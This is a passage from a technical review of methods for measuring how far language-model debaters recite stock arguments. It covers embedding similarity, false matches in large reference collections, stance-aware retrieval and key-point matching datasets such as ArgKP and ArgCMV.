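Lai's study is more relevant here because it uses debates between current or recent models. However, it measures how much each turn resembles earlier turns in the same debate, not how much it recites outside material. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championships of 2023 to 2026. They debated each motion in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, for a total of 426 debates. Each debate had two models per side and eight turns of four or five sentences.

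Lai found each claim's highest cosine similarity to any claim from an earlier turn, then averaged these maxima over the turn. Similarity was higher in Chinese debates than in English ones with all three embedding models, by 0.047, 0.053 and 0.047. With BGE-M3, the model used for most of the analysis, the averages were 0.708 for Chinese and 0.662 for English. The other four languages scored below English with BGE-M3 but above it with the other two models.

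An embedding model might give higher cosines to any two Chinese sentences, regardless of meaning. To check this, Lai estimated how similar claims were to claims from unrelated debates in the same language, and subtracted that background level. The Chinese–English difference shrank to 0.015 with BGE-M3 and 0.034 with LaBSE, and reversed to −0.0075 with multilingual-E5-large. When Lai also adjusted for how much the background scores varied, the difference was positive for all three models. Both calibrations are reasonable, but with multilingual-E5-large they give opposite results about which language had more repetition.

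As another check, Lai translated the Chinese debates for 30 motions into English and scored them again. The difference measured by BGE-M3 fell from 0.047 to 0.009, so most of it came from the language of the text or the way the model embeds that language. Similarly, if one debater model uses short, general sentences and another uses long, specific ones, their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to recitation.

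#### Agreement with people

To find out what the scores meant for individual arguments, Lai had annotators label 200 pairs, each containing a claim and its nearest earlier claim. The labels were "new", "topically related", "partial repetition or extension" and "substantive repetition". The annotators gave the same label to 83% of the pairs, so people could apply the categories fairly consistently.

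Cosine similarity agreed only weakly with the labels. Its Spearman correlation with them was 0.195, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Its AUC was 0.591, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair labelled as repetition will score higher than a randomly chosen pair that isn't.

Lai also scored the same pairs with a cross-encoder, a model that processes both texts together instead of embedding them separately. Lai then tried DeepSeek-Chat, giving it the two claims and the annotators' instructions.

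| Scorer | Spearman correlation | AUC, partial or substantive repetition | AUC, substantive repetition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 cosine | 0.195 | 0.591 | 0.638 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.255 | 0.634 | 0.645 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.553 | 0.640 | 0.813 |

DeepSeek-Chat ranked the pairs best but labelled them badly. It labelled 167 of the 200 pairs as new, while none of them were new in the final human labels. It found substantive repetition in 1.5% of the pairs, while the annotators found it in 19.5%. A researcher who relied on its labels would conclude that the models hardly ever repeated themselves. Its ranking is still useful because people can label a sample and use those labels to set the cutoff.

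The low correlation for cosine similarity is partly due to the choice of pairs. Every claim was paired with its closest predecessor, so the sample contained none of the unrelated pairs that embeddings separate easily. But detecting recitation involves similarly hard pairs, since the program has to judge whether a claim makes the same argument as the nearest known one.

Substantive repetition was more common among the highest-scoring pairs. In one extreme case, one model wrote that the quality of art "can be assessed objectively" and another later wrote that it "can be evaluated objectively", for a cosine of 0.997. DeepSeek-Chat classified 200 pairs from the top tenth of scores and labelled 28.5% as redundant restatement, 36.5% as refinement or extension, and 35% as rebuttal or response. A person checked only 20 of these labels, so the exact shares are uncertain. But many high-scoring pairs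 were not redundant, so a high cosine is better treated as a reason to read a pair than as proof of repetition.

#### Averages over many debates

The score works better as an average. When Lai told the models to introduce at least one new argument, example, mechanism, effect on a group, or tradeoff in each turn, average similarity fell in every language and with every embedding model. The drop for English was 0.022 with BGE-M3 but 0.006 with multilingual-E5-large, so cosine differences can't be compared across embedding models.

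Results for individual motions were unstable. On one motion, the difference between Chinese and English was 0.102 in the first run and about 0.02 in each of two reruns. A researcher who wants to know which motions produce the most recitation should therefore run each debate several times.

### Replacing earlier turns with a reference collection

Lai's formula can measure recitation instead of self-repetition if a reference collection replaces the earlier turns. A debater who makes eight different stock arguments without repeating any will have low similarity to the earlier turns but high similarity to the collection. A debater who invents one argument and repeats it throughout the debate will have the opposite pattern. Reporting both scores would help distinguish these cases.

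Lai's comparison with human labels doesn't apply to the new score. The annotators judged pairs of claims that the same extractor had taken from the same debate. A debate archive contains essays by people, with their own vocabulary and level of detail, and a curated list may state each argument very generally. Running the same extractor on the archive would reduce this mismatch, but the researcher would still need people to label a sample of matches between speeches and the collection before relying on any threshold.

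The other big change is the number of items each claim is compared with. By the last turn of one of Lai's debates, there are roughly 27 earlier claims, while a reference collection can have thousands or millions of items.

### Why large collections produce false matches

The more items a program searches, the higher the best cosine is likely to be, even if none of the items makes the debater's argument. Suppose that an unrelated item passes the threshold with probability p, and that this happens independently for each of n items. All n items fail to pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one false match is:

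P(false match) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, the chance that a unit falsely matches at least one item is 2.7% in a collection of 27 items, 9.5% in one of 100 and 99.3% in one of 5,000. With the largest collection, nearly every argument will look recited. To keep the false-match rate at 5% with 5,000 items, p would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, use nearly the same formula to calculate how often an irrelevant document will outrank the relevant one. They also added strings of random letters to a collection in which each search query had a known relevant passage. With their best embedding model, at least one random string outranked the relevant passage for 2.1% of queries with 100,000 strings and 7.0% with 100 million. This never happened with keyword search. The embedding model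 is old, and newer ones may well handle random letters better.

These results also show the limits of the formula. If every string had an independent chance of outranking the passage, and that chance were the same for every query, an error rate of 2.1% with 100,000 strings would imply an error on virtually every query with 100 million, but the actual rate was 7.0%. The strings' embeddings were close together, so each additional string added little, and some queries were probably much easier to confuse than others. Arguments about a motion also cluster, since many people make the same few points. The formula shows why collection size matters, but the false-match rate has to be measured.

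#### Remedies

A researcher can make scores comparable by using the same number of reference items for every motion. Lai similarly limited the comparison to 5 or 10 earlier claims, and the difference between Chinese and English remained largely intact. With a large archive, a researcher could draw 100 items at random for each motion, score the speech against them, and average the results over many draws. This allows a fair comparison of motions or debaters, but it will miss most of the known arguments in the archive, so it can't show where a particular argument came from.

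The researcher can also set the threshold using arguments that should not match, by comparing human arguments about unrelated motions with the collection and picking a cosine similarity that only 5% of them exceed. This accounts for the collection's size and for how its items cluster. Arguments about unrelated motions are easy to tell apart, so the researcher should add pairs of different arguments about the same motion. A person should also read the apparent false matches, since some will be all-purpose arguments, such as the black-market argument, that apply to both motions.

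Human speeches on the same motions should go through the same search, since a large collection will produce false matches for them too.

Another remedy is to use the search only to find candidates and have a second matcher decide which ones match. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used this approach to look for reworded test questions in the training data of the language model Olmo 3. For programming problems, they took candidates from the 0.1% of training items with the highest cosines and asked a language model whether each was equivalent to the test problem. It rated almost none of the candidates with the lowest cosines as equivalent, compared with between 60% and 85% of those with cosines above 0.8.

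Only 28.4% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, had an equivalent as their closest match, but 75.9% had one among the closest 100 in each dataset. A program that checks only the closest match can therefore miss a known argument ranked lower. Programming problems have clearer conditions for equivalence than arguments do, so finding matches in debate transcripts may be even harder.

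Checking 100 candidates also increases the number of false matches. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that the language model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people considered different. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates would produce five or six false matches. The researchers had a stronger model check every pair that the first one accepted. In *IronLLM* (2026), the developers sent pairs with a cosine above 0.8 to a language model and then inspected them by hand.

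### Shared topic and opposed stance

When a collection covers the right motion, most false matches will be between different arguments on the same topic, which are hard to separate. For the UKP ASPECT corpus, crowd workers rated the similarity of 3,595 pairs of sentences on 28 controversial topics. On part of this corpus, an embedding model from 2019 had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 65 out of 100, compared with 78 for humans. Newer models should do better, but judging by the human score, people also disagree about which arguments are similar.

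Training an embedding model on arguments can help it recognize similar ones, though perhaps less for new motions. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) tested this on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments counted as similar only if they shared both their claim and their reasoning. When the researchers trained the model on two topics and tested it on the third, its correlation with human ratings was about 7 points lower. A model that matches debate arguments should therefore be tested on motions it wasn't trained on.

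Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, propose comparing premises and conclusions instead of whole texts, because embeddings also respond to features that have nothing to do with the reasoning. A language model first breaks each argument into its premises and conclusion. The similarity of two arguments is then a weighted average:

similarity = σ × (overlap of premises) + (1 − σ) × (overlap of conclusions)

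The overlap of premises is the number the two arguments share, divided by the number of distinct premises in both. The overlap of conclusions is the same ratio for the statements that follow from each conclusion. The weight σ is between 0 and 1. If the deposit argument has the same conclusion as a listed argument but none of its premises, and σ is 0.5, the similarity is 0.5. An exact paraphrase would score 1. Keeping the two overlaps separate would be even more useful, because new support for a conclusion would appear as a shared conclusion with different premises. The method depends on the language model dividing arguments correctly, and debaters often leave premises unstated. Heldring and Torres report that the method beat standard embeddings in a classification task, which is only indirect evidence that it would match arguments well.

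#### Arguments on the opposite side

Two sentences can be alike in everything except which side they support. In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil used arguments from Kialo to test whether embeddings capture this difference. They compared the cosines of agreeing pairs with those of opposing pairs using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence for a widely used embedding model was 0.004, so its cosines were almost useless for telling agreement from opposition. A much larger embedding model based on a language model had the same weakness.

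Further training on Kialo arguments raised the divergence to 0.44. The researchers then searched 2.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress for text similar to "Abortion is healthcare". One of the original model's closest results was a tweet saying that abortion is not healthcare. The researchers used the share of results from Democrats as a rough proxy for agreement with the query. Among results above a fixed cosine similarity, that share rose from 76% to 91% after the training. But the number of Democratic tweets found fell from 98 to 43, so the trained model may have missed many that agreed. If such a model were used to compare a debater's arguments with a reference collection, it could make the debater look more original just because it found fewer known arguments. The threshold therefore has to be set again after any such training.

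More recent embedding models accept an instruction along with the query, such as a request for arguments that attack a claim. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) found that these instructions had little effect. With the strongest model tested, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Using a second model to rescore the results reduced this only to 38.5%. Training the embedding model on pairs of opposing arguments reduced it to 2%.

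The training had a side effect that Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. The model relied so heavily on words such as "supporting" and "attacking" that it began to retrieve arguments with the right stance about the wrong claim. On one test set, the share of such arguments rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. The researchers reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, by adding training examples about other claims and artificial arguments with the stance reversed but most of the wording unchanged.

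Even a perfect stance-aware model would not be enough to detect recitation. The waiting-list argument and the argument about owning one's body both support legalizing the organ trade, but a debater who makes one has not recited the other. Training that moves the embeddings of all supporting arguments closer together could make the arguments harder to tell apart.

A simpler solution is available for debates, because the transcript shows which side each speaker is on. If the collection is also labelled by side, the program can limit its comparisons to arguments for the debater's side. Curated lists and Kialo usually have such labels, but newspaper archives don't. The program will then miss some borrowing, since debaters sometimes adopt a point from the other side. In one of Lai's Arabic debates, a speaker for each side made nearly the same claim, that international trust and legal expertise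 are no excuse for excluding the poor.

#### Rebuttals

A rebuttal often has to restate the argument it answers. If a supporter of an organ market says it would save patients on the waiting list, the opponent might reply, "A market would not save patients on the waiting list, because people who now donate for free would stop." The reply will have a high cosine with the stock argument it rejects. Lai's annotators found the same pattern in an English debate, where a speaker took up an earlier point about flexibility to challenge it. The pair had a cosine of 0.705, and both annotators labelled it as partial repetition or extension.

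Instructing the extractor to separate what the speaker asserts from what the speaker attributes to the opponent can prevent some of these errors. In the example, the extractor should record the claim that free donations would fall and leave out the claim about saving patients. The program can then compare the remaining claim with arguments against legalization. It may well find a match, because the claim that payment would reduce free donation is itself a stock argument.

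## Matching arguments to curated lists of key points

Curated lists avoid many of the false matches that large archives produce because they are small. A list has perhaps a dozen key points for a motion, so a program can compare every argument unit with every key point, and a person has time to check the program's decisions. However, the results depend heavily on how general the key points are and which arguments the list leaves out.

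### Building and using a list

An expert writes the key points for each side of the motion before seeing the transcripts. A matcher then compares each argument unit with every key point on the debater's side and gives each pair a score, usually between 0 and 1. A pair is a match if its score is at least some threshold t. For a speech with n units and a list of K key points, a researcher can report two figures:

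share matched = (units that match at least one key point) ÷ n

key points covered = (key points that match at least one unit) ÷ K

The units that match nothing are the remainder, which a person should read.

The invented speech on the organ trade has five units, and the invented list has four key points. Suppose we add a fifth key point, "Donors deserve payment for the risk they take", and a matcher gives the following invented scores.

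| Argument unit | Closest key point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | A legal market would save patients on the waiting list | 0.99 |
| Own kidney | People have a right to decide what happens to their bodies | 0.91 |
| Clinic's deposit | Legal sales would be safer for sellers | 0.74 |
| Criminals | Bans create dangerous black markets | 0.66 |
| Court award | Donors deserve payment for the risk they take | 0.34 |

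With a threshold of 0.5, four of the five units match and the speech covers four of the five key points, so both figures are 80%. The unmatched unit is the court award. With a threshold of 0.7, the sentence about criminals no longer matches and both figures fall to 60%. With a threshold of 0.3, all five units match, including the court award, which is not on the list.

The two figures often differ. A debater who makes the waiting-list argument in five ways has a matched share of 100% but covers only one key point. A debater who works through a memorized list will score high on both, but so will one who has thought of all the obvious arguments independently.

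The match for the clinic's deposit reflects only its stock conclusion, so finding new support still requires a separate comparison of reasons.

The matched share also depends on how the researcher divides the speech. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 legal submissions written by models. They agreed on the count for only one submission, mainly because one assistant used a broader definition of an argument. If an annotator treated the sentences about the deposit and the criminals as one argument about safety, the organ-trade speech would have four units, and its matched share would be 75% instead of 80%.

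### How many of people's arguments a list covers

The best evidence on normal match rates comes from Bar-Haim and colleagues, who compared a professional debater's key points with arguments from crowd workers. The debater spent 10 minutes per side listing possible points, merged related ones and kept those that crowd workers seemed most likely to think of. The whole list took two working days, so making one for a new set of motions is fairly quick.

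The researchers removed crowd arguments of low quality or unclear stance and sampled 250 per topic. Eight annotators then read each argument alongside the key points for its side and marked every key point that fitted, or "None". After the researchers discarded unreliable answers, 6,568 arguments remained. An argument matched a key point if at least 60% of its annotators chose that key point, and had no key point if at least 60% chose "None". All other arguments were ambiguous.

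Coverage was 72.5% by this rule, and 22.8% of the arguments were ambiguous. One ambiguous argument was that homeschooling lets parents push fringe views on their children. More than 40% of annotators matched it to the key point that homeschools can't be regulated, and more than 40% matched it to the key point that parents aren't qualified as teachers, but neither match reached 60%. An argument like this is hardly new, even though annotators didn't agree on which key point it matches.

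If 75% of a model's argument units matched such a list under the same rule, the model would be about as conventional as the crowd workers, and the figure alone would not be evidence of recitation. *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues, 2020) reported similar coverage in a later experiment. An expert wrote 70 key points for ten combinations of topic and side, again without seeing the arguments. A program assigned each argument to its closest key point, and annotators accepted 70.8% of the assignments. The true coverage was probably somewhat higher, since the program may sometimes have chosen the wrong key point when a right one was available.

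The normal rate depends on how many annotators have to agree. Friedman, Dankin and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the 2021 Key Point Analysis Shared Task*, describe a competition that used ArgKP, the dataset from the first study, plus three new test topics. They calculated coverage under a strict rule, which counts a pair as a match if at least 60% of annotators accept it, and a relaxed rule, which counts it if more than 15% do. Across the three parts of the data, coverage was 69% to 72% under the strict rule and 91% to 95% under the relaxed one. A model with a match rate of 85% would be well above the human baseline under the strict rule but below it under the relaxed one.

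#### Agreement between annotators

Annotators often disagreed about whether a key point matched an argument. Bar-Haim and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa was 0.44, and the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.50. One person's matches are therefore an unreliable basis for a recitation score, and it is better to combine several people's.

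Another professional debater, who had not helped build the dataset, matched 100 arguments to key points and agreed much more closely with the final labels (kappa = 0.82). However, the final dataset left out every pair that between 15% and 60% of annotators had accepted, so the comparison covered only the clearer cases. Agreement on a complete debate transcript would probably be lower.

The researchers also removed 135 of the 378 key points because fewer than three arguments matched them. This makes sense for summarizing what a crowd thinks, but it makes the published dataset less reliable for detecting recitation. An argument that matches a deleted key point will look new, even though an expert thought of it within ten minutes.

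### Programs that match arguments to key points

The oldest successful matchers are pair classifiers. A pair classifier takes an argument and a key point together as input and estimates the probability that they match, having been trained on human-labelled pairs. Bar-Haim and colleagues trained the language model BERT this way, and it did much better than cosine similarity between BERT embeddings. Cosine scores also performed poorly in Lai's study of debates.

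A contrastive matcher embeds the argument and the key point separately and is trained to place matching pairs closer together than non-matching ones. *Key Point Analysis via Contrastive Learning and Extractive Argument Summarization* (Alshomary, Gurcke and colleagues, 2021) describes a matcher of this kind, which won the 2021 competition. This matcher embeds the key point together with the topic, which should help it interpret short key points.

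More recently, researchers have asked a general-purpose language model whether an argument matches a key point. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT did this badly. *ARGCMV* (Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2025) reported much better results with GPT-4o.

| Matcher on ArgKP topics | Kind | Measure | Score |
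|---|---|---|---|
| BERT embeddings (Bar-Haim and colleagues) | Cosine similarity | F1 | 0.40 |
| BERT (Bar-Haim and colleagues) | Pair classifier | F1 | 0.73 |
| ALBERT (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues) | Pair classifier | F1 | 0.81 |
| Competition winner (Alshomary and colleagues) | Contrastive | Mean average precision, strict | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT (van der Meer and colleagues) | Prompted model | Mean average precision | 0.17 |
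| GPT-4o (Gurjar and colleagues) | Prompted model | Average F1 | 0.84 |

These scores are not all comparable. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted matches that are correct, with recall, the share of true matches found. ALBERT had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.75, so it missed a quarter of the true matches. Gurjar and colleagues report an "average" F1, which may include scores for the easier task of recognizing pairs that don't match, so GPT-4o was not necessarily better than ALBERT.

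Mean average precision is higher when a program ranks true matches above false ones. In the competition, Friedman and colleagues paired each argument with its highest-scoring key point, then scored only the half of these pairs the program was most confident about. A program could therefore get a perfect score and still be wrong about every argument in the other half, where most of the unmatched arguments should be. A researcher looking for new arguments needs to know how well the program handles those unmatched arguments.

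ChatGPT's low score may partly reflect how van der Meer and colleagues used it. ChatGPT judged many arguments at once, whereas GPT-4o judged one pair at a time. ChatGPT's yes-or-no answers also gave little basis for ranking pairs. Current models are much stronger than either and probably match arguments to key points better, but ArgKP is a poor test of this because its labels have been public for years. Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, warn that the models they tested may have seen the data in training. A new sample of debate transcripts, labelled by people, would be a better test.

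#### From scores to decisions

The rule for turning scores into matches also affects the result. Under a "best match" rule, the program assigns each argument to its highest-scoring key point, however low the score. Every argument therefore gets a match, which makes the rule useless for detecting recitation. Adding a threshold solves that problem, and ALBERT got its F1 of 0.81 this way. The program still assigns at most one key point to each argument, so it can undercount the key points a speech covers. Bar-Haim and colleagues also tried a rule with two thresholds, which accepts two key points if both exceed the lower threshold and at least one exceeds the higher. This rule gave the best result for BERT.

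A match score is a poor guide to how many people would agree with the match. Van der Meer and colleagues compared the scores from four matchers with annotator agreement on two datasets, and the highest correlation was 0.21. Arguments that score near the threshold are therefore not necessarily the ones people find difficult, so a person should check some decisions with scores far from the threshold as well as the borderline ones.

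#### Counting the key points covered

Altemeyer and colleagues tested language models on a task close to measuring how much of a list a debater covers. Four people with experience in argument research counted how many of an expert's key points each set of short summaries covered. GPT-4o-mini did the same, with its answers averaged over ten runs. Its coverage scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the people's average scores, compared with 0.54 for the best trained matcher. When the researchers averaged separate correlations for each topic and side, the figures were 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.70 for the best trained matcher. The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.70 with one another, so the model did about as well as could be expected. However, the summaries were nearly as short and general as the key points, and arguments from a debate would be harder to match.

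A count alone is hard to check, so the model should also list the pairs it considers matches. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a suitable procedure, which was used to compare feedback on scientific papers. GPT-4 extracted a numbered list of comments from each piece of feedback, then listed the matching comments by number and explained each match. Most pairs didn't match, so a random sample would have contained few matches to check. The researchers instead drew 400 pairs that GPT-4 had matched and 400 that it had not.

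A similar check can correct the matched share for a set of speeches. Let m be the share of argument units that the matcher marks as matched, a the proportion of those that people confirm, and b the proportion of the unmatched units that people say do match a key point. Then:

corrected share = m × a + (1 − m) × b

If m is 70%, a is 90% and b is 40%, the corrected share is 63% + 12% = 75%, which is close to the original 70%. But the matcher left 30% of the units unmatched, and only 18% of all units were correctly left unmatched. A matcher can therefore be good enough to compare two debaters and still be a poor way to find new arguments. Friedman and colleagues saw something similar in the competition, where the programs that ranked individual matches best were not the ones that best reproduced how common each key point was.

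### Unmatched arguments that are not new

Bar-Haim and colleagues suggest using key points to detect novelty, by looking for unexpected arguments that match nothing on the list. A debate speech may have only one or two unmatched units, so this could save a researcher a lot of reading. But an argument may match nothing for many reasons besides novelty.

The most direct evidence comes from *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (Shi and Cocarascu, 2026), which re-examined the arguments labelled as unmatched for one topic in the competition's test data, mandatory vaccination for children. Two annotators each judged a separate share of the arguments. They saw each argument with the full list of key points for its side and could choose one key point or "None". They chose "None" for only 33.6% of the arguments overall, with individual rates of 40.0% and 28.1%.

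Each argument had only one new annotator, who could accept any key point, whereas a match in the original data required several people to choose the same one. Some of the disagreement may come from that difference, so two thirds of the original labels were not necessarily wrong. Still, treating the unmatched arguments as new would have been a mistake for most of them, in the new annotator's judgment.

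An argument can also go unmatched because it is vague or incomplete. In the first ArgKP study, arguments with no key point were shorter than those with one, and those with several were the longest. Longer arguments have more chances to match something. If an extractor shortens "A legal market would let hospitals plan transplants, so fewer patients would die waiting" to "Hospitals could plan transplants", the stock argument may look new because it no longer matches the key point about waiting lists.

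Matchers also miss connections that require background knowledge. One crowd worker argued that the state should not subsidize journalism because journalism is essential to democracy and free expression. Annotators matched this to a key point that government intervention risks introducing bias, but the BERT classifier gave the pair a low score. The argument never mentions bias, and a reader must infer why a subsidy would threaten free expression.

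Before calling a unit new, a person should check in the transcript that it is a complete argument and compare it with the whole list of key points. If it still has no match, they should then search a larger collection.

### Broad and overlapping key points

A list can also make debaters look less original than they are if its key points are too general. If a list on the organ trade included "A legal market would benefit society", nearly every argument for the motion would match that point. Friedman and colleagues note that very general key points can raise a system's matching score, so they had people judge the quality of the key points separately.

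In the vaccination debate, two systems in their study selected the same key point, "Vaccines help children grow up healthy and avoid dangerous diseases", but one matched it to 35% of the arguments that had any match and the other to 77%. The breadth of a key point therefore depends partly on the matcher. It also depends on the topic. When Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues applied their debate threshold of 0.856 to product reviews, about 90% of the comments on most topics fell under a single key point. The topics were narrow, such as the sound quality of a music player, and the researchers had to raise the threshold to 0.999. A narrow motion may likewise need a higher threshold than a broad one.

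Expert lists may be especially prone to this problem. Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues compared an expert's 70 key points with 70 that a program had extracted from arguments on the same topics. The expert's points were generally more abstract, and some covered several of the extracted ones.

Matchers can wrongly pair even a specific key point with an argument that makes a different point. In one case, a matcher paired the argument that criminals deserve to be caught by any means, including entrapment, with the key point that entrapment is sometimes the only way to catch them. The argument is about what criminals deserve, not what the police need. In another, a matcher paired "Women should be able to fight if they are strong enough" with a key point about women who choose to serve in combat. Such errors matter for detecting recitation because a small change to a stock argument may be the debater's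 own contribution.

Human labels can have the same problem. Shi and Cocarascu asked annotators to review the arguments originally labeled as matching each key point and select those that really expressed its reasoning. They selected 68.3%, compared with 85.7% for key points and groups of arguments produced by the language model Qwen3-235B. Only one person judged each topic, but the original labels are clearly not a perfect standard for testing matchers.

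Overlapping key points mainly distort the count of how many a debater covers. Shi and Cocarascu's annotators judged that 52.5% of the expert's key points were enough to express all the distinct ideas on the lists. For mandatory vaccination, the list had separate key points for saving lives, protecting others, preventing the spread of disease and the effectiveness of vaccines. An annotator merged these four into "Child vaccination saves lives" and kept one other, that children should not suffer from preventable diseases. With the original list, a debater could cover four of the five key points with what the annotator considered a single idea.

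But merging key points can go too far. Protecting others should be its own key point, because the danger to other people is arguably the main reason to make vaccination mandatory instead of just recommending it. The researcher could keep both broad and specific key points in a two-level list, with protecting others and preventing the spread of disease under "Vaccination saves lives", and report matches at both levels. Counting how many human arguments match each key point would also help identify the ones that are too broad.

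### Arguments missing from the list

Omissions from these lists are partly deliberate. Bar-Haim and colleagues' expert chose the arguments that crowd workers were most likely to make, so less obvious arguments were unlikely to be included, even if specialists knew them well. A language model may have been trained on specialist writing. If it recites an argument about organ markets from a medical ethics journal, comparing its output with a list of seven popular arguments will make the recited argument look original.

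Experts can also miss more ordinary arguments. On vaccination, one program extracted two key points, about keeping schools safe and about avoiding pandemics. Friedman and colleagues suggest the expert may have overlooked them, although the expert's list included related points. Asking several experts to write lists independently would reduce such gaps, but someone would need to check the combined list carefully for overlap.

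Adding rare arguments to the list doesn't fully solve the problem, because matchers tend to be worse at recognizing them. Van der Meer and colleagues sorted key points by the number of arguments that matched them, then tested matchers on the least common ones first. Accuracy was generally lower for rare key points in ArgKP and in Perspectrum, a dataset from debate websites. ChatGPT had this weakness on all three datasets in the study. The contrastive matcher, which was trained on both ArgKP and Perspectrum, lost almost no accuracy on rare key points in Perspectrum, so training on varied arguments may help. Gurjar and colleagues' later result for GPT-4o is a single average, so it doesn't show whether newer models still have this weakness.

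Rare arguments are worth the extra effort because they may contain much of the new material. In the third dataset, which came from a public consultation on COVID-19 policy, 64% of the noun phrases in arguments for the less common key points never appeared in arguments for the common ones. The figure was 40% for Perspectrum and 17% for ArgKP, whose developers had removed the rarest key points. This suggests that people who make unusual arguments often talk about different things, although new vocabulary doesn't prove that an argument is new.

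#### Lists made from the arguments themselves

One way to avoid omissions is to derive the key points from a collection of arguments instead of relying on an expert's memory. Shi and Cocarascu did this for a new dataset, ArgKP-X. They drew samples of 30 to 50 arguments from the competition's test topics, had a language model group them and write key points, and then had people correct the groups. Annotators preferred the new key points and matches to the original ones for all 15 samples.

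A test for recitation must take its key points from arguments other than the ones being tested. A list derived from a model's own speeches would cover nearly everything the model said, including any argument it had just invented, and one derived from the human baseline would make people look more conventional than the model. The researcher therefore needs a third, fairly large set of arguments. Two of Shi and Cocarascu's samples on regulating social media shared themes such as free expression, but one also emphasized platform accountability, while the other emphasized crime prevention and user data. A list based on either sample would have missed some of the other's arguments.

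ArgCMV, Gurjar and colleagues' dataset, has the same limitation when used as a reference list, because a language model wrote its key points after reading the arguments. It is more useful for testing matchers on realistic debate. Its 12,262 arguments come from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The arguments average 197 tokens, compared with 20 in ArgKP, and match an average of 2.8 key points each, compared with 0.76.

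GPT-4o matched arguments to key points in ArgCMV, and two of the researchers checked its matches for 100 arguments. One judged 82% of the assigned key points correct, and the other 92%. They estimated that GPT-4o had found 85% and 92% of the key points it should have assigned. Shi and Cocarascu object that nobody corrected the errors the check found, so a program that disagrees with an ArgCMV label may be right.

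Like debate speeches, and unlike the separate sentences in ArgKP, the forum arguments also refer back to earlier comments. If a debater says, "That would only make the shortage worse", matching it requires knowing what "that" refers to. The extractor should therefore be given the preceding turns and write out the reference, for example as "Paying donors would make the organ shortage worse", before the matcher compares the unit with the list.

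## Finding known claims and all-purpose arguments in whole speeches

A researcher can start from a known claim and ask whether a speech makes it, instead of dividing the speech into argument units and looking each one up. Starting from the claim can catch an argument that the speaker develops over several sentences or only implies, which an extractor might miss. IBM's researchers studied this approach because Project Debater had to recognize its opponent's arguments before it could rebut them. They published labels for hundreds of speeches by expert debaters, which give a human baseline for how often a debate speech contains known claims.

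The reverse search does not measure how much of a speech is stock. A speech that makes four of the 12 claims on a list might contain one other argument or ten. To find out, the researcher still has to extract the speech's units and compare them with the list.

### How Project Debater prepared for its opponent

Lavee, Orbach and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Effective Rebuttal*, collected well-formed claims for the opponent's side from news articles, then checked which of them the opponent made. Project Debater could instead have quoted claims directly from the opponent's speech, but people who speak without a script repeat themselves and break off sentences, and speech recognition software transcribes some words wrongly. The paper points out that a single error of this kind makes a quotation unusable in a live debate.

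The news collection had about 10 billion sentences. For each motion, a program retrieved sentences that might contain a relevant claim, and a neural network ranked them. Other programs marked where each claim began and ended and predicted which side it supported. In 86% of cases, the result was a real claim and the predicted side was correct.

Lavee and colleagues searched the speeches only for claims of at most 10 tokens, because longer ones may combine several ideas. They also dropped claims that named a particular person, place or organization other than the topic, and claims with a word such as "this" that referred to something outside the sentence. The remaining claims are general enough that many speakers might make them. The search could therefore miss a familiar example about a particular country, even if a debater is reciting it.

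### Explicit and implicit mentions

Nine expert debaters recorded 400 speeches, two against each of 200 motions, such as "We should introduce compulsory voting". The speeches averaged 29 sentences, and the search produced an average of 12.2 claims to look for in each. Seven crowd workers read or listened to each speech and decided which of these claims the speaker had made.

At first the crowd workers labeled each claim "mentioned" or "not mentioned", but they often disagreed about claims that a speaker had alluded to without stating. Lavee and colleagues therefore divided mentions into explicit and implicit ones. For both kinds, the sentence formed by putting "the speaker argued that" before the claim must be true.

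In an explicit mention, the speaker states the claim, perhaps in different words. A speaker who calls organic food "simply healthier" explicitly makes the claim that organic products are better for health. The guidelines describe three kinds of implicit mention:

- The claim generalizes what the speaker said. A speaker who would let people make decisions that are physically bad for them implies a general right to decide about one's own body.
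- The claim summarizes a longer argument. A speaker who says that water fluoridation prevents dental problems and has passed many tests without proven side effects implies that it is safe and effective.
- The claim follows from the argument. A speaker who says that drug users without a needle exchange will share dirty needles and spread HIV implies that needle exchanges could reduce disease.

The annotators were not supposed to add a logical step of their own. For example, if a speaker says international aid has problems but is still valuable, that doesn't count as arguing for fixing it, because the speaker never said anyone should fix the problems.

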